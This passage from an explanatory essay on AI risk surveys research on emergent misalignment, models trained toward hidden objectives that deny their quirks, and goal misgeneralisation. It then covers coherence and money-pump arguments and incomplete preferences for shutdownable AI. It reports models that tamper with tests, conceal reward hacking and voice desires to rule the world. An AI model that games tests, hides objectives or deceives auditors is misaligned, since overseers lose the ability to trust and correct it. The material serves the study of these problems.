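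The most powerful feature responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and to attempts by users to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features related to sarcasm. In every case they examined, the change in the toxic persona's activity distinguished the misaligned models from the rest. This activity began to rise when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the usual test.

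They also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. This too caused misalignment, and in its written reasoning the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. A single number carries far less information than thousands of example answers, so the training seems unlikely to have built this character from scratch.

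Later studies support the idea that the characters exist before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant internal directions from a model before it is trained to misbehave, and compares them with random directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

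To find where the characters come from, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for misalignment. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

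The persona explanation isn't settled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training might instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while holding its imitations of other characters steady, to test whether the assistant still becomes misaligned.

This is a problem for Heylighen's claim that human texts are highly unlikely to contain criminal plans and will typically condemn them. Crime novels contain many such plans. To predict human writing well, a model has to be able to predict what a murderer would say, and it can't do that by learning only the author's values. Heylighen is probably right that models absorb values along with knowledge, but they absorb many incompatible values, and later training affects which of these appear in their responses to users.

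### Traits that change together

These experiments give the orthogonality thesis some support. A model that had been a polite assistant became far less pleasant after the training, though its abilities stayed much the same. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a system's knowledge keeps its values from changing.

The experiments give less support to the idea that engineers can adjust a model's goal on its own. When Betley and colleagues changed how a model wrote code, what it said about enslaving people changed too. Wang and colleagues found that a little more training could reverse the effect. After about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o behaved well again on nearly all their questions. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the original training had been on code.

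The traits don't always appear in the same combination. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful recommendations. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of behaviour.

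These results mostly link one trait to another, though, while the orthogonality thesis is about links between goals and intelligence. A model might have to take on cruelty and deceit together, but be able to do so at any level of skill.

The bundles also resemble familiar characters. Bad training made the models act like stock villains, and none of them adopted a goal like counting grains of sand. For a system that learns from human writing, a goal that many fictional characters share may be much easier to reach than one that nobody has ever had. If so, the no-extra-difficulty version of the thesis is false for this way of building AI, but that would be of little help to people if villainous goals are among the easy ones.

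### Training a model towards a hidden objective

Researchers have also given models strange aims on purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic wrote fictitious documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers trained a model on the documents, then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

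The model also exploited flaws that Marks and colleagues had left out of the later training. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of tricks, roughly to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Marks and colleagues then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

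*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to a collection of models with various hidden quirks. One model is meant to give only favourable feedback to Anthropic's researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the trainers first teach the quirk with synthetic documents or transcripts, then add examples in which an assistant shows the quirk but denies having it when a user confronts it.

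This doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these models against a standard set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its quirk more than half the time when given a suitable prompt, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 passed.

People can sometimes train a working chatbot towards an aim that no human has. This is only modest support for the possibility version of the thesis, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes is far from a final goal that would organise everything a system did. It is also little evidence of what ordinary training produces, since the trainers put some effort into getting these results.

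### Goal misgeneralisation and catastrophic goals

Training can produce an unintended aim when that aim leads to the same behaviour as the intended one. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent to open chests in a video game using keys. Collecting every key was a good policy during training. When the researchers moved the agent to levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and neglected the chests. It could still find its way around, but it used that skill for something its trainers didn't want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

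In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts that such things happen but says they are far too mild to support the argument for catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation "comes close" to the indifference to human disempowerment that the argument needs, and that many examples involve very simple systems.

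He also expects the problem to shrink as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Language models understand morality quite well, so they don't take badly worded instructions literally. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

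The same model, GPT-4o, began giving malicious answers after Betley and colleagues trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When Wang and colleagues trained it on bad advice about car maintenance and asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank, something Thorstad says his own scruples would stop him from doing. A model's good answers after one course of training therefore don't show that its understanding of morality would keep it behaving well after another.

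It is also unclear whether greater capability solves the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models they tested were the least affected. The evidence doesn't yet favour either Thorstad's prediction or the opposite one.

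One of the models that learned to cheat on programming tests was far more capable than the key-collecting agent. Wang and colleagues describe a model in the o3-mini family that was trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests its code had to pass. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80 per cent of the time, while a copy trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader hardly ever did. This fits poorly with Thorstad's suggestion that the worrying examples come from simple systems.

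His main conclusion still holds, however. Cheating on a programming test is very different from trying to take power from humanity, and the weak grader had rewarded the model for cheating. The fine-tuned models talked about enslaving people in response to questions, which is different from working towards it. These cases make it more believable that capable systems will have seriously bad aims, but none of them involved a system pursuing a catastrophic goal over time.

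### Why conduct does not reveal a final goal

In the levels where the key-collecting agent trained, its behavior looked the same whether it was after keys or chests. The researchers found out which it was after by building levels where the two aims would lead to different behavior. With a language model, there are far more possible aims, and it is harder to think of a test that would distinguish them.

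A model that refuses to help a user make a bomb might be trying to protect people, to get a high score from whoever is grading it, or to continue the conversation as a conscientious assistant would. It might also have a different aim and behave well because it expects its developers to retrain it if it doesn't. All four explanations predict the same refusal, but only the first involves a final goal of keeping people safe. In the second and third cases, the model might have no lasting goal at all.

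Asking a model about its goals doesn't help much, since training also shapes what it says about itself. The AuditBench models learned to deny their quirks. The misaligned GPT-4o said that AIs should rule the world, but the persona research suggests that it may have been reproducing what a film villain would say.

More testing helps only if it covers the situations in which a model would misbehave. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which some remedies for emergent misalignment merely hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

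Looking inside a model is more promising, because researchers can change a feature and observe the effect. Strengthening the toxic persona feature causes bad answers, but a feature can make a model talk like a villain without representing a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be a system that kept working towards the same result when its instructions, role and available means all changed, and when that result no longer earned it any reward.

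## What incoherent preferences cost an agent

A system that keeps working towards the same result has to want something definite. The paperclip maximiser does, but another agent might have contradictory preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Many writers on AI risk have argued that such an agent will throw away things it values, and that a highly capable AI will therefore have coherent preferences. They usually support this with a theorem about utility functions and a story about a series of bad trades.

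### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
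- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p, and otherwise Z, to one that gives Y with probability p, and otherwise Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

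Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An agent's utilities come from its attitude to risk. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, the middling outcome has utility p. A paperclip maximiser that assigns 0.1 to a hundred paperclips and 1 to a thousand would give up a guaranteed hundred for any gamble with more than a one in ten chance of a thousand.

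A utility function describes preferences compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but an agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank all ten in one list, and ten numbers are enough to predict its choices among infinitely many gambles on those outcomes.

The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, whereas Savage's later theory derives them from its preferences. Neither result implies that any real agent meets the conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that neither result contains anything about losing money or being exploited. Anyone who thinks an agent will suffer for breaking the conditions needs another argument.

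### The money pump

The usual argument is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes how a fairly sensible person might have circular preferences. A customer in a café prefers less sugar in her coffee when she can't taste the difference, and she can't tell one lump from two, or two from three. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

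Suppose she has A and will pay $1 to swap her cup for one she prefers. A waiter offers her C, then B, then A. She accepts each time and ends up with A again, but $3 poorer. The waiter can then repeat the same offers.

This wouldn't happen in most cafés, because the waiter would have to know her preferences, make his offers in the right order and be willing to cheat her. She would still have some trouble ordering from a menu with all three cups on it, because she would prefer another cup to whichever one she chose.

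She could also refuse to pay for swaps. Gustafsson answers that someone who really prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay something for it, however little. That is reasonable for most preferences, but if she pays very little, she loses very little, unless the waiter can repeat the trick many times.

Foresight protects her better. Suppose she knows that the waiter will offer C, B and A once each, in that order. If she accepts B, she will then accept A and end up back with A, $3 poorer. If she refuses B, she will be only $1 poorer and will have C, which she prefers to A. So she buys C and keeps it, and by her own standard she has done better than if she had kept A.

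For a time, many philosophers thought foresight protected an agent from money pumps. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, then described a pump that works on agents who plan ahead, in which the exploiter keeps offering trades after a refusal. To work out what she would do later, however, the agent has to assume that she would go on choosing rationally even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible and offer another pump.

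Gustafsson's book gives a version without the assumption, called the Upfront Money Pump. The customer has A. The waiter offers to leave her alone with it for $1. If she refuses, he will offer her a free swap of A for B, and go away if she accepts. If she refuses B, he will offer her a free swap of A for C.

She can work backwards. If he offered C, she would take it, so refusing B would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B, even with $1 less, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. In a longer version, she would pay more than $1,000,000 to keep A, provided that a penny more or less would never change her preferences between the cups.

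She can escape this too if she decides at the start to refuse everything and then sticks to her decision. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so doesn't require her to stick to the plan. His argument matters for whether circular preferences are irrational, but less for predicting what a machine will lose, because engineers might build one that keeps to its plans. Such a machine would sometimes have to turn down C even though it preferred C to what it had.

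People can lose money in a similar way by violating independence. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people choose the certain million and also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let a be the utility of $1 million, b the utility of $5 million, and 0 the utility of getting nothing. The certain million is better only if 0.11a is greater than 0.10b, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is better only if 0.10b is greater than 0.11a. No utility function fits both choices.

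Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. For $1, a dealer swaps it for an 11 per cent chance of entering a second draw, in which 10 of 11 balls pay $5 million and the other pays nothing. This gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million overall, which she prefers. If she reaches the second draw, the dealer offers to replace it with a certain $1 million for another $1. If she likes certainty enough to accept, she is back to her original 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but has paid $1, or $2 if she reached the second draw. Here too she could protect herself by anticipating the second offer.

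### A loss that needs no exploiter

A charity with $1 million wants to save as many lives as it can. Programme A saves a life for every $100,000 and programme B saves one for every $500,000. If the charity splits its money evenly, it saves five lives through A and one through B, six in all. If it spends everything on A, it saves ten. Splitting the money is therefore worse by the charity's own standard, even though nobody has tricked it.

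A charity that splits $1 million evenly between two programmes might pay $500,000 to save a life in one while declining to save a life for $100,000 in the other. Whenever the price of saving a life differs between two programmes, the charity can save more people by moving money to the cheaper one, provided that programme can use it. The charity has saved as many people as it can only when no such move remains. If the cheaper programme had room for only $500,000, for example, the even split would be the best available.

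*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a similar mistake. An imaginary assistant program arranges a gym membership for its owner at $5 a week. It agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership. The gym made all the offers, though not necessarily to exploit anyone. Each step seems good if the program weighs money against gym time differently in different comparisons.

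Losses like these should be more common than money pumps, because any agent with limited resources has to divide them among competing uses. But whether a choice counts as a loss depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose the charity also cares about treating two regions fairly, and values helping both as much as saving five extra lives. Then the split scores 11 and spending everything on A scores 10. An observer who saw only how the charity spent its money could not tell whether it had made a mistake.

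### Whether any behaviour counts as incoherent

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pressed this point much further. He argues that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Consider a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define its utility function as

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

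The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other action would have scored less. So it maximises expected utility perfectly, although it has no goal in any ordinary sense.

We can defend the café customer in the same way. Perhaps she wanted to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and thought doing so was worth $3. Grace compares her to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't used her as a money pump, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

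Gustafsson considers a related defence, in which the customer says that A for $1 is a different outcome when she could have kept A for free. He replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices will break a rule of rationality. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This restores the money pump argument, but the argument then relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, and that judgement doesn't follow from the theorem.

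Shah's argument defeats one common line of thought, that a superintelligent AI is dangerous because it must maximise expected utility. In a world without uncertainty, the theorem's conditions require little more than a ranking of outcomes. It would be very odd if a ranking alone made a machine dangerous, since the danger comes from which outcomes the machine ranks highly.

Defenders of the older argument reply that nobody will build the twitching robot on purpose. Developers train AI systems by scoring results, and a system that wastes effort will score lower. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to care about outcomes in the world, and Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents. But the reply depends on facts about developers and training, which nobody can derive from a theorem about preferences.

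### Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence

Grace has two objections to Shah. She says that an argument about AI risk only needs to show that some behaviour is likely, so it matters little that coherence doesn't completely rule out any behaviour. She also says that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

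She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting together. The other are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, a twitching creature that really wanted something else, and could notice and correct its own faults, would eventually stop twitching.

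According to Grace, an incoherent agent might reform itself, its designers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. The reformed agent will waste less, so it will usually pursue its aims more effectively.

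This is plausible, but the pressure could be very weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold for a risk of loss to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which could be hard if it involves a relationship among all its preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. Grace notes that people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions.

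Becoming coherent can also hurt an agent. Camara showed that an agent with limited computing power may serve its goal better through choices that fit no continuous utility function, so making those choices consistent could harm the agent more than the inconsistency does.

Some odd preferences give an agent no reason of its own to change them. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. This is strange but consistent, like a steady indifference to pain on Tuesdays. The owner of such a machine might still object. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the machine buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money, which gives him a reason to change the machine.

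### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to reform

Grace assumes that an agent that can see its own incoherence will want to get rid of it, though she says in a footnote that this isn't clear to her. The café customer is $3 poorer, but she paid for three swaps that she valued at more than $1 each. By her own preferences, she has gained if she adds up the swaps but lost if she compares her situation at the end with her situation at the start. As AI Impacts points out, an agent in her position might conclude that losing money is good because it is equivalent to a series of good exchanges.

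A small inconsistency can affect all of an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It won't mind buying an apple for $2 and then selling it for $1, so it is indifferent to losing a dollar and, if it repeats the trades, to losing any amount. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Eventually it is committed to valuing everything equally. It then values becoming coherent no more than staying as it is or becoming even less coherent.

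Most people, though, feel cheated when someone shows them that they have paid $3 for nothing, and they look for the preference that caused it. One explanation is that wanting money is connected with nearly everything else they want, while preferring C to A affects only their coffee. If the customer gave up her preference for C over A, her cycle would end and the rest of her life would go on as before, whereas learning to enjoy losing money would disrupt much more. It is therefore sensible for her to change her coffee preference, but this doesn't prove that every incoherent mind would see it that way.

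The charity avoids this puzzle because it has a single standard, the number of lives saved. By that standard, its way of dividing the money is a mistake. Once someone points this out, it has a clear reason to move the money, because doing so serves a goal it already has. The argument for reform is strongest when an agent pursues a coherent final goal inconsistently, and weakest when the final goals themselves are inconsistent, because then there may be no settled standard for judging what a loss is.

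### Preferences with gaps

Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI cite and found none that proves their frequent claim that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

Some of these results do concern losses but establish less than the claim requires. Dutch book arguments, for example, are about beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. She will pay $1.20 and get back $1. This shows that her probabilities are incoherent, but not that her preferences are. Another result, the complete class theorem, connects expected utility with undominated policies, but it assumes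 that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Some critics think Thornley has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the phrase only ever meant a family of results about avoiding particular kinds of self-defeat. They may be right about the term, but the argument for completeness is still missing, and a utility function can describe an agent only if the agent's preferences are complete.

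Thornley distinguishes two ways to have no preference between options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once it contains one more bill. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent that has one has incomplete preferences, even though it will choose something when it has to.

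A gap in her preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she might accept. Then someone offers her the egg alone for the album, and she might accept that too. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg but has lost the dollar. Unlike the café customer, she could have refused either offer without going against anything she wanted.

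Thornley therefore suggests that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When she swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, she turned down the egg and the dollar. The egg alone is worse than the two together, so under this rule she keeps the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, if she knows what offers are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. To make her do that, the rule would have to forbid some option B because B was worse than an earlier option A, and make her take some option C that was worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so the rule would forbid C as well. If everything ahead was worse than A, she would have foreseen this and chosen A to begin with.

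Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness. If Thornley is right that the rule blocks them, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity are weakened too, because they all assume complete preferences. The café customer can still be money-pumped, since she has a preference between every pair of cups.

### A rule for choosing between plans

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by Wentworth and Lorell, takes the opposite view. Its example is an agent that won't swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. Wentworth once thought these preferences were fine, but now argues that they lead to a dominated strategy. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and could swap it for an anchovy pizza, then swap that for a mushroom pizza with extra cheese. If it refuses every swap that isn't a definite improvement, it will never get the extra cheese.

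This is a real loss, but it comes from considering each swap separately. An agent that looked ahead could compare plain mushroom to mushroom with extra cheese, and would make both swaps.

Sami Petersen (2023) generalizes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. (He is not the Petersen who argued that a superintelligence might become ethical by making its goals coherent.) His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent finds the plans that are acceptable from its current position. If there are several, it rules out any that was worse than another of them from an earlier position, then picks any of the rest. It may have to remember what was available before, but it never has to choose something it likes less.

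The rule builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences need not be complete or even fully transitive. They need only meet a weaker condition, which rules out any cycle that includes a strict preference. The coffee preferences fail this condition, while the preferences about the egg and the album meet it.

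Sami Petersen distinguishes pumps that force an agent into a loss from pumps that only allow one. He proves that when outcomes are certain, no pump can force a loss on an agent that meets Bradley's condition, even if the agent never looks ahead. If the agent also plans ahead using Petersen's rule, it will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Versions of the result hold when outcomes depend on chance. So an agent can have incomplete preferences, and therefore no utility function, without being exposed to these losses.

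The agent still has to know roughly what choices are coming. If it takes one option and then discovers that the other led to something better, it will regret its choice. But an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake, so the loss comes from ignorance, not from the gap in the agent's preferences.

An agent that follows such a rule for long enough may also end up acting as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turns down limits what it can choose later. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has limits. Suppose an agent can compare any two eggs with different amounts of cash attached, and any two albums with different amounts of cash, but never an egg with an album. However many unexpected offers it receives, it will still be free to choose either the best egg or the best album. If no new options appear, no trammelling occurs.

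In a comment on the article, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan arbitrarily. From then on, the agent behaves just like one with complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

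The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI that will let people shut it down. Wentworth fears that such an AI might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. If so, gaps would not make the AI safe. But Wentworth's objection doesn't show that they would make it less effective, since the mule gets the hay and loses nothing by its own standard.

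### How much incoherence costs

A careful planner need not lose anything by having preferential gaps, or by having strange preferences that stay the same. An agent with circular preferences can lose a great deal, but only if something keeps leading it around the circle and it cannot commit to a plan. Even then, it is worse off only according to those of its preferences that value what it lost.

An agent with inconsistent exchange rates achieves less than it could whenever it divides limited resources between uses that serve the same goal. The size of the loss depends on how inconsistent the rates are. If a life cost $110,000 through programme B instead of $500,000, splitting the money evenly would save about 9.5 lives on average instead of 10. The charity would lose less than 5 per cent, and might reasonably decide that reviewing its budget wasn't worth the trouble.

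An agent can therefore be somewhat incoherent and still very capable. A machine might want as many paperclips as possible, but prefer red ones to blue, blue to green and green to red. If it used 1 per cent of its resources on endless repainting, it would still have 99 per cent left for making paperclips. It would make slightly fewer than a machine that didn't care about colour, and people would have almost as much reason to fear it.

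## Whether conflicting goals weaken an agent

The machine that keeps repainting its paperclips wastes resources because its preferences about colour are circular. An agent can also have several goals that call for different actions, as most people do. How much this weakens the agent depends on what it does when its goals conflict.

The machine that always values one staple as much as two paperclips will make fewer paperclips than one whose only goal is paperclips, but it loses nothing by its own standard and can plan just as skilfully. A married couple with one savings account may have no fixed rate for trading one goal against another. He wants a boat and she wants a new kitchen, so they bargain, and perhaps settle on the kitchen this year and the boat in three years. Bargaining takes effort and they may strike a poor deal, but the money still buys things that one of them wants.

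Suppose one part of a house's control system runs the heating whenever the temperature is below 24 degrees, and another runs the air conditioning whenever it is above 18. On a mild day, the house would stay at 21 degrees with both off. If both run and cancel each other out, the house still stays at 21, but the owner pays for the electricity. This kind of conflict is inherently wasteful because each part spends resources undoing the other's work.

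### Two goals that share ten hours

Goals can interfere with each other even when pursuing one doesn't undo progress on the other. Suppose a woman has ten hours for two projects that matter equally to her, writing a novel and restoring a piano. Each switch between them takes half an hour, because she has to clear the table and find her place again. If she switches every hour, she makes nine switches and loses 4.5 hours, which leaves 5.5 productive hours, or 2.75 for each project. If she spends the first half of the day on the novel and the second half on the piano, she switches once and has 9.5 productive hours, or 4.75 for each. Both projects gain two hours, so she has reason to accept this plan whichever project she cares about at the time.

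Sticking to the plan may be harder. Halfway through the day she will be absorbed in the novel, and if she just does whatever absorbs her at the time, she may never get to the piano. She may need something to hold her to the agreement, such as a friend who is coming at three to help with the strings.

Switching less often isn't always better, since some jobs can't wait. A woman who cared only about the piano would lose just as much by moving back and forth between sanding the case and tuning the strings. The loss comes from a bad schedule, which conflicting goals make more likely, but an agent that can make agreements with itself can avoid the loss without giving up its goals.

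### An agent as a committee

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) models an agent with conflicting goals as a committee that changes nothing unless every member agrees. In his example, a committee of two chooses a pizza, and one member cares only about having pepperoni while the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either or both toppings, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse, because one member would lose its topping.

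To an outsider, this committee looks like one agent with incomplete preferences, which keeps whichever topping it already has. Nobody can use it as a money pump if both members dislike losing money, because a series of swaps that ended with the same pizza and a dollar less would require at least one member to accept a loss along the way, and that member would veto the swap. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, though some need more than two members.

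The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on their history. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit although it has no single utility function. A market in which cautious traders have grown rich will hold different investments from one in which reckless traders have, even at the same prices. The market cannot choose between these two situations, because the traders will never vote to redistribute their money.

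Wentworth suspects that people are like this too. If an AI could read someone's preferences from a complete scan of their brain, he would bet that it would find several optimisers negotiating with one another. Readers of the essay pointed out that the model's results depend mostly on the unanimity rule, which minds may not follow. For example, the part of a dieter that wants to lose weight often cannot veto eating cake. If the parts may interact by any rule, then a model of the mind as several parts is a weak explanation, because it can explain any behaviour.

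A committee with vetoes can avoid being cheated and still get very little done. Grace's couple, stuck in their parked car because they can't agree where to go, lose no money by sitting there. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes weak efficiency from strong efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can money-pump it, and strongly efficient if it also takes every certain gain open to it. One speaker thinks many real systems are weakly efficient but far fewer are strongly efficient. The other expects sufficiently competent members of a group to find the gains they are missing.

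Wentworth later came round to something like the second speaker's view. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell show how members with vetoes could do better by signing a contract. Their example has two people who must share a pizza and who value the toppings differently:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from the swap to anchovy, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 from the swap to pepperoni. If they give up their vetoes and make both swaps, each is better off by 1.

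The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose David and John expect ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and twenty to swap anchovy for pepperoni over a year of dinners. If neither ever uses his veto, John gains 30 and David gains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance to the contract. If David and John toss a coin when they sign, and David gives up his veto only if it lands heads, each can expect to gain 10. Once David has given up his veto, they behave like a single agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that conflicting parts have an incentive to become one utility maximiser.

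*Why Not Subagents?* admits that its argument has gaps. If David and John expect different offers, there may be no odds they both like. It is also strange that they look ahead when they sign a contract but judge each swap only by the pizza in front of them. In a comment on the paper, Thornley blames the loss on this short-sighted veto rule, which Sami Petersen's careful planner doesn't use.

Both sides can accept that uncoordinated vetoes harm an agent and that there are ways to avoid the harm. Agents differ in how easily their parts can make binding commitments. People do it clumsily, with deadlines, deposits and promises to friends. A program that can rewrite its own code might do it in a moment, so a deadlock that lasts for years in a person might not last long in a machine.

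### Values that depend on the situation

Every member of Wentworth's committee takes part in every decision, and their utilities never change. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a looser model called *shard theory*. During learning, rewards strengthen particular influences on an agent's decisions, called shards, and each shard is active mainly in situations like those in which it formed. A man who has loved dogs since childhood may go a whole workday without thinking about them, then cross a busy road to pet one.

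*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay from 2023, relies on this theory to argue against the common picture of advanced AI as a maximiser of one fixed utility function. Its main evidence is that mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although evolution selected them only for leaving descendants. The essay's author expects training to produce AI systems with a similar mixture. The author also doubts that such systems would choose to become simple maximisers, and asks whether readers would take a pill that did this to them. Most people would presumably refuse, because the pill would remove most of what they care about. (The author describes all this as speculation held with low confidence.)

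An agent can consistently care about different things in different situations, such as wanting to pet dogs when they are nearby and to finish a report when they aren't. This becomes a problem when decisions made in one situation undo those made in another, as when someone sets an alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning.

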